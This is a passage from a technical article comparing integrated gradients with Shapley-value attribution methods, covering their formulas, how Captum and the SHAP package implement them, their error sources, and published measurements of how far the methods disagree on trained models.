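The SHAP program attributes 22 more to the first feature than integrated gradients does, whereas Baseline Shapley, using the same baseline as integrated gradients, attributes 10 less. The extra reference input in the SHAP program reverses the direction of the difference. It also makes the second feature's attribution negative, because moving $x_2$ from 2 to 1 lowers the output.

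Programs can also differ in the output they explain, the value function, the size of the features and the accuracy of the estimate. The difference between their results equals the gap only when all of these match. The SHAP package for Python and Captum, Meta's library for PyTorch networks, are both widely used and open-source, and they differ on several of these points.

### Scores and probabilities

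A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A feature's attributions for the logit and the probability can have opposite signs. Suppose a model has one feature and two classes, and the feature raises the score for "dog" from 0 to 2 and the score for "cat" from 0 to 3. The feature's attribution is 2 for the dog score but −0.23 for the dog probability, which falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley agree on both numbers because each method attributes the whole change in output to the only feature.

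How much the two methods differ also depends on which output is explained. In the logistic regression, they agreed on the log-odds but not on the probability. The example in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation computes attributions for class probabilities, whereas tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap*, a function for networks that take DNA sequences, assumes that the model returns logits.

Two SHAP explanations can differ even when both are in log-odds. With one option, the Kernel explainer in the SHAP package averages the model's probabilities over the reference inputs and then converts the average to log-odds. If the model gives two reference inputs probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the average is 0.745, so the explanation starts from log-odds of 1.07. A program that explains the log-odds directly would average 0 and 4.60 and start from 2.30.

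### Baselines and background data

Integrated gradients in Captum uses one baseline for each input it explains, and sets it to zero if the user doesn't supply one. Depending on how the user prepared the data, zero can mean a black pixel, no income or, if the features are standardized, the average of the data. The paper *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common baselines for image classification, and leaves the choice to the user.

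The choice of baseline matters because a feature at its baseline value gets no credit from either method. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a photograph always get zero, even if the network recognizes a shape by its dark parts. This property can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for features the applicant can't change, such as age. All the credit then goes to features the applicant can change.

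SHAP programs usually take a set of reference inputs, called the background data. For large problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or a clustered summary of the data. Replacing the set with its average changes the result for a nonlinear model. In the cubic example, the average of $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$ is $(1,1)$. From there, Baseline Shapley gives 208 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, compared with 202 and −18 when the program uses each input separately and averages the results.

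Randomly sampling the background data also adds noise. According to the SHAP package's documentation for its Deep explainer, the error in the expected output shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so 100 reference inputs give a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of reference inputs. To rule out this noise when comparing programs, tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* generates 20 shuffled versions of a DNA sequence once and passes the same 20 to each program.

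### Conditional and interventional SHAP

Background data can enter the value function in two ways. If $X$ is a random input from the data, the conditional and interventional value functions are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S;\, X_{N \setminus S})\big].$$

The conditional version averages the model's output over inputs that share the explained input's values for the features in $S$. The interventional version inserts those values into every background input and averages the outputs. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, interventional SHAP is Baseline Shapley averaged over the background inputs.

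Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but as *The Kernel SHAP Method* explains, their Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent. The distribution of the absent features then doesn't depend on the values of the present ones, so the conditional value function equals the interventional one.

The two versions can disagree completely about a feature. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, a model computes $y^2$ and ignores its other feature, $x$. Almost all the data points are $(x,y) = (1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, in equal numbers. The input to explain is a very rare third point, $(5,5)$. The model's average output is about 2.5 and its output at $(5,5)$ is 25, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the two features.

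| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature present | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only $x$ present | 25 | 2.5 |
| Only $y$ present | 25 | 25 |
| Both present | 25 | 25 |
| Credit to $x$ | 11.25 | 0 |
| Credit to $y$ | 11.25 | 22.5 |

The unused feature gets 11.25 under the conditional version because $x = 5$ occurs only with $y = 5$, so anyone who learns $x$ also learns the output. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude from such a result that it does. The 11.25 is instead a sensible measure of how much the feature helps someone predict the model's output. Only the interventional version is suitable for comparison with integrated gradients, because integrated gradients doesn't depend on correlations in the data and always gives an unused feature zero.

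Conditional SHAP is also hard to estimate. If no training input shares any feature value with the explained input, as often happens with continuous data, fixing the first feature's value singles out the explained input, so that feature gets credit for the whole change in the model's output. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model computes. One remedy is to count nearby values as matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions depended on how near the values had to be. They tested this on a linear model of diabetes progression that uses only three of its ten features and was trained on data from 442 patients. The conditional method also gave credit to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

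They also argue that conditional SHAP violates linearity, but the mismatch they find comes from changing the set of players. For the model $y^2 + x$ in the same example, each feature gets 13.25. If $y^2$ and $x$ are explained separately, with only the feature each model uses as a player, $y$ gets 22.5 from $y^2$ and nothing from $x$. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25.

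"Assuming independence" can mean that the absent features are independent of the present ones or, more strongly, that all features are independent of one another. Suppose that two features are always equal, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally common, and that the model computes $x_1x_2$. The average output is 0.5. Making the features independent of each other adds the combinations $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which lowers the average to 0.25. The output at the explained input $(1,1)$ is 1, so the features then share 0.75 instead of 0.5, and each gets 0.375 instead of 0.25. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, a method that Datta, Sen and Zick published in 2016 makes the stronger assumption. The Kernel explainer in the SHAP package takes all the absent features from the same background input, which preserves the correlations among them, so it gives each feature 0.25.

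### The size of a feature

Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* treats every number in the input as a separate feature unless the user supplies a map that groups them. Grouping pixels into patches makes the calculation practical, but a patch's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its pixels' separate values. The program also copies a group's value to each of its members. If a patch of four pixels gets 0.8, all four show 0.8, so adding up the pixels counts the patch four times.

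The SHAP package can also restrict the coalitions to those allowed by a hierarchy of correlated features. It then calculates Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value in which the features in a group are added consecutively. This restriction contributes to any difference between the resulting attributions and those from integrated gradients.

### Integration error

With everything else fixed, a program still has to approximate either an integral or an average over a vast number of orders. Integrated gradients needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each point on the line. Captum uses 50 points by default, and Google Cloud's documentation also recommends starting with 50.

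An inaccurate integral usually fails the completeness check. For the cubic from $(0,0)$ to $(5,1)$, ten equal steps with the derivatives taken at the end of each step give attributions of 207.9 and 41.6, which add up to 249.5, while the output rises by only 216. Captum can report this discrepancy as a "convergence delta". Its default method, Gauss-Legendre quadrature, chooses points and weights that integrate polynomials exactly up to a high degree, and two points would be enough for the cubic. But in networks with rectified linear units, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so the method loses much of this advantage.

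Attributions can add up to the correct total even when each one is wrong. For $x_1^3 - x_2^3$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, a program that evaluates the gradient only at the end point returns 3 and −3. These add up to 0, which is the change in output, but the correct attributions are 1 and −1. Repeating the calculation with more points reveals errors that cancel in this way. Captum also has a setting that omits the factor $x_i - x'_i$ and returns average slopes, which need not add up to the change in output even when the integral is exact.

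### Sampling the Shapley value

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most networks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the practical limit at 20 to 25 features, and 20 features already have about a million coalitions. The exact routine in Captum is practical for even fewer features because it goes through every order in which features can be added, instead of every coalition. It needs 4,320 model evaluations for six features, which have only 64 coalitions, and the documentation recommends it for fewer than seven features.

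Permutation sampling draws orders at random and averages the marginal contributions. Its error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* gives this rate and describes a method that chooses the orders and their weights more carefully, so that doubling the number of orders halves the error.

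To estimate Shapley values, Captum samples 25 feature orders by default. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists one forward pass per feature for each order. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so treating each number as a feature takes about 3.8 million forward passes. Grouping them into 100 patches reduces this to 2,500. Integrated gradients needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, regardless of the number of features.

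The SHAP package's Permutation explainer runs through each feature order both forwards and in reverse. When two features interact, the one added later receives the effect of the interaction. Reversing the order changes which feature comes later, so each gets half on average. A single pair of orders therefore gives exact Shapley values for models with no interactions among three or more features. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves this for paired permutation sampling and for the paired version of Kernel SHAP. It also shows that the errors of both estimators approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, which justifies the usual confidence intervals.

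Each forward-and-reverse cycle takes $2(n+1)$ evaluations for every background input, and the default is ten cycles. With 100 features and 100 background inputs, that comes to 202,000 model evaluations for one prediction.

Completeness cannot expose sampling error here, because the credits from every order add up to the correct total. For $x_1x_2x_3$ from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, the order 1, 2, 3 gives all the credit to $x_3$, and the reverse order gives it all to $x_1$. Averaging the two gives 1/2, 0 and 1/2, which add up to 1 even though the correct values are 1/3 each. To detect the error, a user has to look at how much the estimates vary between orders. The R function *permshap* reports standard errors, and the SHAP package's Permutation explainer has an option for error bounds that is off by default.

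### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP's weighted regression has one coefficient per feature, and the coefficients must add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. A coalition of $k$ out of $n$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For $x_1 + x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the outputs are 1 with only $x_1$ present and 0 with only $x_2$, and the weights are equal. The coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$ must add up to 2, so the regression minimizes

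$$(1 - a_1)^2 + (0 - a_2)^2 = (1 - a_1)^2 + (2 - a_1)^2.$$

The minimum is at $a_1 = 1.5$ and $a_2 = 0.5$, the values that the two orders of arrival gave.

The SHAP package evaluates $2n + 2{,}048$ coalitions by default, which covers all of them for up to 11 features. For larger models it draws a sample, and both the sampling and the package's feature selection can cause error. Since version 0.47.0, the program by default selects ten features and assigns zero to the others. If a model adds up 100 features that each contribute 1, the program enforces completeness by dividing the whole 100 among the ten selected features, about 10 each. Ancona and colleagues had already noted that this kind of feature selection biases the estimates, and drawing more coalitions doesn't remove the bias. Computing Shapley values for all the features requires turning the selection off.

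Captum's *KernelShap* uses a single baseline, zero unless the user chooses another, so it estimates Baseline Shapley. It samples 25 coalitions by default according to the function's signature, but 50 according to the text below it. Neither is enough to determine the coefficients of thousands of pixels, and the documentation recommends grouping the features first.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by working through the network one operation at a time. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation for the explained input with its activation for a reference input. For an operation with one input, such as a rectified linear unit, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in the output by the change in the input. The program uses this ratio, called a multiplier, in place of the derivative in backpropagation. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019)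 describes how DeepSHAP represents a missing feature by its value in a background input. The program repeats the calculation for each background input and averages the results.

Shapley values do not in general obey the chain rule, as Ancona and colleagues point out, so combining exact Shapley calculations from each step can still give the wrong total for a feature. For example, a network could compute the cubic by first adding $x_1$ and $x_2$ and then cubing the sum. The sum rises by 6, of which 5 comes from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$. The cube has only one input, which receives the whole rise of 216, so its multiplier is $216/6 = 36$. Multiplying along the chain gives 180 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_2$. These are the integrated-gradients attributions, whereas the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

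The same thing happens in any network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Along the straight line from baseline to input, a hidden unit's average slope is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, which is the Rescale multiplier. So, despite its name, DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule computes integrated gradients averaged over the background for such a network.

In deeper networks, DeepSHAP can differ from both the Shapley value and integrated gradients, and its result depends on how the network arranges the calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with inputs going from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to $x_3$ and half to the product $x_1x_2$, which it splits equally, so $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 1/2,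 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both give each input 1/3, however the network computes the product.

For the minimum of two numbers, the way the program computes the function determines whether DeepSHAP reproduces the integrated-gradients or the Baseline Shapley values. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(5,1)$, and suppose a network computes it as $x_2 - \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. The rectified unit outputs zero at both ends, so its multiplier is zero and the attributions are 0 and 1, as for integrated gradients. If the programmer calls PyTorch's built-in minimum function instead, the rule in Captum's source code for operations with two varying inputs gives 0.5 and 0.5, the Baseline Shapley values. The code applies the same rule to products and quotients, and according to a code comment, the split matches the SHAP package's Deep explainer. Captum's general documentation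 still lists only the Rescale rule, so the software version may also affect the result.

The SHAP package checks by default that DeepSHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. This check can reveal an operation that the program doesn't handle correctly, but shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 pass it. More background data doesn't correct them either. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* accurately states that the method is limited to approximating SHAP values for a linearized version of the network.

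Ancona and colleagues proposed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which avoids the chain rule. For each coalition size, it represents the network's input over random coalitions as two probability distributions, one with the feature and one without. It passes both through the network and takes the difference between the expected outputs. This approximates Baseline Shapley with a zero baseline, and the error comes from approximating the distributions inside the network. According to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, the method needs many more model evaluations than DeepSHAP.

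### Gradient SHAP and expected gradients

Gradient SHAP, also known as expected gradients, has a Shapley name but an Aumann-Shapley formula. innsight's *Expected Gradients*, the documentation of an R package, gives it as

$$E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right],$$

where $x'$ is a random background input and $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For a fixed $x'$, the average over $\alpha$ is the integrated-gradients formula. Expected gradients is therefore integrated gradients averaged over baselines, just as interventional SHAP is Baseline Shapley averaged over baselines. The difference between them is the average gap.

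Averaging can make this difference small, because gaps from different baselines may cancel. In the cubic example, the gap for the first feature is 10 from $(0,0)$ and −6 from $(2,2)$. Expected gradients gives the two features 204 and −20, compared with 202 and −18 for the SHAP program. But the gaps don't always cancel. With $(0,0)$ as the only background input, expected gradients converges to 180 and 36, and sampling more points doesn't remove the gap of 10 for the first feature.

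The documentation of the SHAP package's Gradient explainer says that integrated gradients are "a bit different from SHAP values" and presents averaging over baselines as a way to approximate SHAP values. It nevertheless labels the results "Estimated SHAP values". Averaging matches the reference data to SHAP's, but it doesn't change how credit is divided for each baseline. According to Captum, the approximation assumes that the features are independent and that the model is linear between the input and the baselines. For the interventional version of SHAP, linearity is a stronger condition than necessary, because any sum of an additive function and a multilinear function is sufficient.

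Sampling adds noise that can be much larger than the gap. In the cubic example with the baseline $(0,0)$, each random point gives an estimate of $648\alpha^2$ for the total, which averages 216 but can be anything from 0 to 648. The standard error of the total is about 86 with five points, the default in Captum, and about 14 with 200, the default in the SHAP package. As with integrated gradients, the discrepancy in the total is a useful warning. Captum can also add random noise to the explained input, which changes the quantity it estimates, but it adds none by default.

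The table lists what each program would compute with unlimited samples and what makes its actual output differ from that target. The entries apply once the user has chosen the features and which output to explain.

| Tool | Target value | Sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (Captum, Google Cloud) | Aumann-Shapley value from one baseline | Too few points on the line |
| Gradient explainer (SHAP), GradientShap (Captum), expected gradients (innsight) | Aumann-Shapley value averaged over the background | Random baselines and random points on the line |
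| Exact Shapley values (Captum) | Baseline Shapley | Rounding only, but feasible for very few features |
| Shapley value sampling (Captum) | Baseline Shapley | Random orders |
| KernelShap (Captum) | Baseline Shapley | Random coalitions, very few by default |
| Permutation explainer (SHAP) | Baseline Shapley averaged over the background | Random orders, if three or more features interact; choice of background sample |
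| Kernel explainer (SHAP) | Baseline Shapley averaged over the background | Random coalitions; selection of ten features; choice of background sample |
| Deep explainer (SHAP), DeepLiftShap (Captum) | Meant to approximate Baseline Shapley averaged over the background | Chaining of layers, which more samples cannot correct; choice of background sample |

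## How large is the difference in trained models?

To measure the gap in a trained model, a study has to explain the same output from the same baseline with both methods. Few studies do this, partly because Baseline Shapley takes so long to compute for large inputs. In those that do, the gap is modest in small networks trained on simulated tabular data, but in image classifiers it can be larger than the Baseline Shapley values themselves.

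### Small networks on simulated data

Feng and colleagues trained networks with rectified linear units on data from two known functions. For each function, they simulated 10,000 cases, drawing every feature uniformly between −1 and 2 and adding random noise with a variance of 0.25 to the outcome. They used both methods to explain the networks' predictions at 100 random points, with the midpoint (0.5 for every feature) as the baseline.

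One function was additive:

$$\max(0, x_1) + x_2^3 + e^{-2x_3} + \frac{1}{1+|x_4|} + \sqrt{|x_5|}.$$

The gap is zero for this function, so any gap in the trained network comes from imperfect fitting. The network's gaps were of similar size for the first three features, smaller for $x_5$ and much smaller for $x_4$. Feng and colleagues judged that these gaps were not substantial.

The other function contained interactions:

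$$x_1 + \dots + x_8 + x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_3x_4^2 + 2\max(x_5, x_6) + 1.5\,|x_7 + x_8|.$$

Here the true gap is zero only for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and we can calculate its exact size for some of the other features. In the formula below, $\Delta_i$ is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline, at most 1.5 in either direction. The gap for $x_3$ is $-\Delta_3\Delta_4^2/12$. Its size averages about 0.05 and reaches at most 0.28, while the feature's Baseline Shapley value has an average size of about 1. The gap for $x_5$ is zero if $x_5$ and $x_6$ move in opposite directions. If they move in the same direction, its size equals the smaller of the two changes. It averages 0.25, compared with an average attribution of 1.5. The gap is about 5 percent of a typical attribution for the smooth interaction and about 17 percent for the one with a kink.

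Feng and colleagues found that the gaps between the two methods were not substantially larger for the trained network than for the true function. They concluded that the choice of method should depend on convenience, and they recommended Baseline Shapley because it also works for decision trees.

The baseline helped keep these gaps small because the midpoint is as close as possible to the data on average. If the baseline were at −1 for every feature, the largest possible change would double to 3, and the largest gap for $x_3$ would grow eightfold to 2.25. The simulations also had at most eight features.

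### Early comparisons with Shapley values

In 2019, Ancona and colleagues measured how far several fast methods, including integrated gradients, were from Shapley values with a zero baseline. They used three networks:

- A fully connected network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, mostly voice measurements. They computed exact Shapley values for 100 cases, which took 262,144 network evaluations per case.
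- A convolutional network classified DNA sequences of 200 letters. For 50 sequences, they sampled orders until the estimates converged.
- LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, classified handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Sampling for 50 images took about four hours.

They compared the sizes of the attributions and the rankings of the features. On all three networks, their own approximation, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, came closer to the Shapley values than integrated gradients did. They described fast gradient-based methods in general as coarse approximations. On the digits, these methods also gave noisier pictures than methods that remove pixels and measure the effect.

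The study treats any distance from the Shapley value as an error. This makes sense for testing an approximation to Shapley values, but integrated gradients computes the Aumann-Shapley value, so part of its distance is the difference between the two values.

A smaller experiment is consistent with this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, trained small networks to predict the reward that sets of 12 or 20 moves earn in a simple grid game. They compared ordinary integrated gradients with a variant that starts from many hybrid inputs and averages the results. The variant's ranking of the moves was closer to the Shapley ranking. The networks were trained only on inputs of zeros and ones, so the training data did not directly fix their outputs at the intermediate values that integrated gradients uses.

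### Moving several features at a time

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) made the comparison practical for larger images. Its method, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, puts the $n$ features in a random order and divides them into blocks of $m$. The blocks move one at a time from their baseline values to their explained values, with all the features in a block moving together in a straight line. While one block moves, earlier blocks stay at their explained values and later blocks stay at the baseline. Integrated gradients divides the change in output from each block among its features, and the attribution is the average over all orders.

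Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley keeps every feature whole and varies the number $m$ that move at once. The result is Baseline Shapley when $m = 1$, where each feature moves alone, and integrated gradients when $m = n$, where all the features move in a single block. The small-step grid described earlier also connects the two values, but it cuts each feature into pieces.

A model that uses only two of its $n$ features shows how the block size matters. If the blocks are equal, the two features land in the same block with probability $(m-1)/(n-1)$, and integrated gradients then divides their interaction. Otherwise one of them moves before the other, and averaging over the two orders gives Baseline Shapley. So

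$$\mathrm{MBS}_i = \mathrm{BS}_i + \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,\mathrm{gap}_i.$$

By linearity, the formula also holds for any sum of functions of two features each. For an image with 784 pixels in eight blocks of 98, the fraction is about 0.12. If two of the pixels entered the model only through the cubic $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, and rose from a baseline of zero to 5 and 1, they would receive about 171.2 and 44.8. These values are close to the Baseline Shapley values of 170 and 46, even though 98 pixels move at a time. Interactions among more than two features can behave differently.

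To estimate the average, the program draws random orders and evaluates the gradient at one random point in each block. With eight blocks, eight gradients give an estimate for every pixel, while sampling one order for Baseline Shapley takes $n + 1$ evaluations of the network. The gradient estimates are correct on average, but they don't add up exactly to the change in output unless the sample is large.

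### The gap in image classifiers

Schut and colleagues first tested a small convolutional network on Fashion MNIST, a set of 784-pixel greyscale images of clothing. For 40 images, they estimated Baseline Shapley from 10,000 random orders as a reference. A second, independent estimate from 10,000 orders was almost identical, so sampling error in the reference was small.

They measured the distance of an attribution map $a$ from the reference map $b$ by the relative squared error

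$$\frac{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}{\sum_i b_i^2}.$$

With eight or more blocks, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley approximated Baseline Shapley with an error very close to 0. With one block, the method is integrated gradients, and its average error stayed above 1.1 regardless of the number of points sampled. A map of zeros has an error of 1, so by this measure it approximates Baseline Shapley better than integrated gradients does.

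An error above 1.1 means that the squared differences between the two maps add up to more than the squared Baseline Shapley values. It doesn't show whether the maps highlight different pixels. Completeness requires both maps to have the same total, so they can't differ only in scale. But integrated gradients could still have larger positive and negative values that cancel in the total. Its maps often have strongly positive and negative pixels side by side, even where the image is nearly uniform. If the two maps had equal sums of squares, an error of 1.1 would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.45, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones.

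The result also shows that having many features does not make the two methods agree. The gap almost disappeared in the earlier example of a cubed sum with many small positive features, but it remains large for clothing images with hundreds of pixels.

Schut and colleagues then turned to ImageNet, a collection of colour photographs in 1,000 classes. They used ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They treated each colour value of each pixel as a feature, which makes about 150,000 features for ResNet50 and 440,000 for the transformer. The table gives the average time in seconds for one random order or, for integrated gradients, one random point on the line:

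| | Fashion MNIST network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 0.33 | 696 | 6,064 |
| Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, eight blocks | 0.014 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

At these speeds, computing a reference from 10,000 orders would take about 80 days for one image with ResNet50 and almost two years with the transformer. Schut and colleagues therefore used two substitutes. One was Baseline Shapley from only 100 orders for ResNet50 and 30 for the transformer, which contains a lot of sampling error. The other was their own method with 128 blocks and 10,000 samples, which had almost converged. Integrated gradients again had an error above 1.1, as did their method with two blocks.

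These ImageNet results come from 16 images for ResNet50 and eight for the transformer. They are weaker evidence than the Fashion MNIST result because neither substitute is a converged Baseline Shapley map. But the error relative to the 128-block reference levelled off at about 16 blocks for the transformer and 64 for ResNet50, which suggests that smaller blocks would change the reference little.

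### What deletion tests measure

Many studies compare attribution methods by their scores on a test and don't measure how far apart the attributions are. In a deletion test, for example, the researcher replaces features with baseline values in order of attribution, highest first, and records the model's output after each replacement. The score is the average of these outputs. A lower score is better because it means the output fell quickly.

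Schut and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 images per dataset, with an all-zero baseline for both the attributions and the deletions. After normalization, zero is the average colour of the ImageNet photographs, not black. They excluded the few images for which the model's output was at least as high at the baseline as at the image. Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley used eight blocks and 1,024 samples, and integrated gradients used 256 points.

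| Ranking | Fashion MNIST network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

SmoothGrad averages the attributions over several noisy copies of the image. It lowered the scores of integrated gradients by roughly half on the first two networks and by about one third on the third network, but slightly raised the scores of Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley. Rapid local variation in the gradient therefore probably explains part of the poor performance of integrated gradients.

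The test also favours Baseline Shapley by construction, because a pixel's Baseline Shapley value is the average drop in output when that pixel is deleted, over all possible orders of deletion. Each partly deleted image is a hybrid input, and a deletion curve follows one of the edge routes backwards. Integrated gradients uses no hybrid inputs except the two end points.

For the cubic from $(0,0)$ to $(5,1)$, for example, both methods rank $x_1$ first. Deleting it first gives outputs of 216, 1 and 0, for a score of 72.3. As shown earlier, adding a term that is zero at all four corners can change the integrated-gradients attributions from 180 and 36 to 80 and 136. Integrated gradients then ranks $x_2$ first, the outputs become 216, 125 and 0, and the score worsens to 113.7. This happens because integrated gradients depends on the function's behaviour inside the box, while the test uses only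 the corners, where the new term is zero.

To study the effect of the baseline, Schut and colleagues computed attributions for ResNet50 from five baselines and tested each set of attributions with all five. The baselines were a black image, a white image, the all-zero input, random noise, and a blurred copy of the photograph. Part of the result is as follows:

| Baseline for attribution | Baseline for deletion | Integrated gradients | Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley |
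|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Black | White | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| White | White | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| White | Black | 0.089 | 0.172 |
| Blur | Blur | 0.071 | 0.016 |
| Blur | Black | 0.057 | 0.074 |

Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley had the lower (better) average score in all five cases with matching baselines. When the baselines differed, it did better in 12 of the 20 comparisons, and integrated gradients did better in the other eight, all of which used a black or white image as a baseline. The advantage of Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley thus depends partly on testing with the same hybrid inputs used to compute the attributions. But the method still did better in all six comparisons between different baselines among the all-zero, noise and blurred ones.

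*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows that even Baseline Shapley does not always give the best ranking for a deletion test, because features can interact. With the function $10x_1x_2 + 6x_3$, baseline $(0,0,0)$ and input $(1,1,1)$, for example, Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both assign the features 5, 5 and 6. The test then deletes $x_3$ first, and the outputs are 16, 10, 0 and 0. Deleting $x_1$ first and $x_3$ second gives 16, 6, 0 and 0, which is a better score because the output falls sooner. For logistic regression, both methods give an optimal ranking, although they assign different amounts of credit.

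Hama and colleagues also compared the two approaches on trained models, using deletion tests and the corresponding insertion tests, which add features instead of removing them. One model was a neural network that predicted house prices in Bangalore, and the other was trained on data from particle physics experiments at CERN. Kernel SHAP did best overall, but integrated gradients was nearly as good and much faster. The difference is much smaller than the one Schut and colleagues found for images, but these tests evaluate how features are ranked and don't measure how far apart the attributions are.

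All but two of the house-price features were binary, such as whether a property has a certain amenity. Integrated gradients needs outputs for values between 0 and 1, which no real house has. Hama and colleagues considered interpolating linearly between the outputs at the binary values. Doing this for every feature would turn integrated gradients into Baseline Shapley, by Owen's theorem. They preferred to feed the network the intermediate values, because the number of combinations to interpolate grows exponentially with the number of features.

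The two rules can also be applied to functions other than the model itself. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) start from averages over observed cases that resemble the explained case in a chosen set of features. They replace the yes-or-no criterion for resemblance with a gradual one so that they can take derivatives. The resulting function is close to multilinear over most of the cube if the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of cases. On particle physics data with 16 features, the Aumann-Shapley version scored almost as well as the Shapley version. Because this result concerns averages of data, it doesn't show how large the gap is inside a network.

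### Credit decisions, heart disease and handwritten digits

Belahcen and Mussard compared Baseline Shapley, which splits interactions equally, with Aumann-SHAP, their method based on small steps. Much of their evidence comes from XGBoost models, which are ensembles of decision trees and can't be explained with integrated gradients. The figures for these models show the effect of dividing features into a finite number of steps, but don't measure the gap in a deep network.

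One comparison used 138 applicants from the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants. XGBoost gave each of the 138 a score below 0.30. Each application was paired with a changed version that scored at least 0.80, with an average of 2.5 features altered. The original application was the baseline. The two methods ranked the altered features differently in 17 cases, or 12.3 percent. This rate counts a swap between two nearly equal features the same as a large reversal, so it is a poor measure of how large the difference is.

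In one detailed example, the score was the lowest of the predictions from a logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost. Changing four features raised this score by 0.657, and the small-step method used five steps per feature.

| Feature | Equal split | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 |

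The checking account's attribution grew by an amount equal to 16 percent of the total rise, and it stayed first, while credit history fell from second to third. These changes are substantial, but Belahcen and Mussard chose this applicant as an illustration, so we can't tell from this case how common such changes are.

The results also depend on how categorical features are treated. There may be no valid input halfway between two categories, so Belahcen and Mussard use a weighted average of the outputs at the two categories. This makes the output linear in that feature. If every altered feature were treated this way, the function would be multilinear and the two methods would agree exactly.

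The heart-disease example, in which cholesterol's share of an interaction changed sign, also used XGBoost and covered only one selected pair of patients. The synthetic test on $x_1x_2^2$ uses the Aumann-Shapley integral as the correct answer, so it confirms that small steps converge to that integral but can't show which method explains a model better.

Their experiment with handwritten digits did use a deep network, a ResNet-18 that classified 99.7 percent of the test images correctly. They took an image of a 1 and an image of a 7 that differed in 109 pixels, ranked those pixels by attribution with each method, and changed the 1 into the 7 one pixel at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The probability of a 7 reached at least 0.5 after four changes with the small-step ranking, which used ten steps per pixel, and after five with the equal-split ranking. It reached 0.9 after six changes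 with both. The average probability over the whole sequence was 0.893 for small steps and 0.892 for the equal split.

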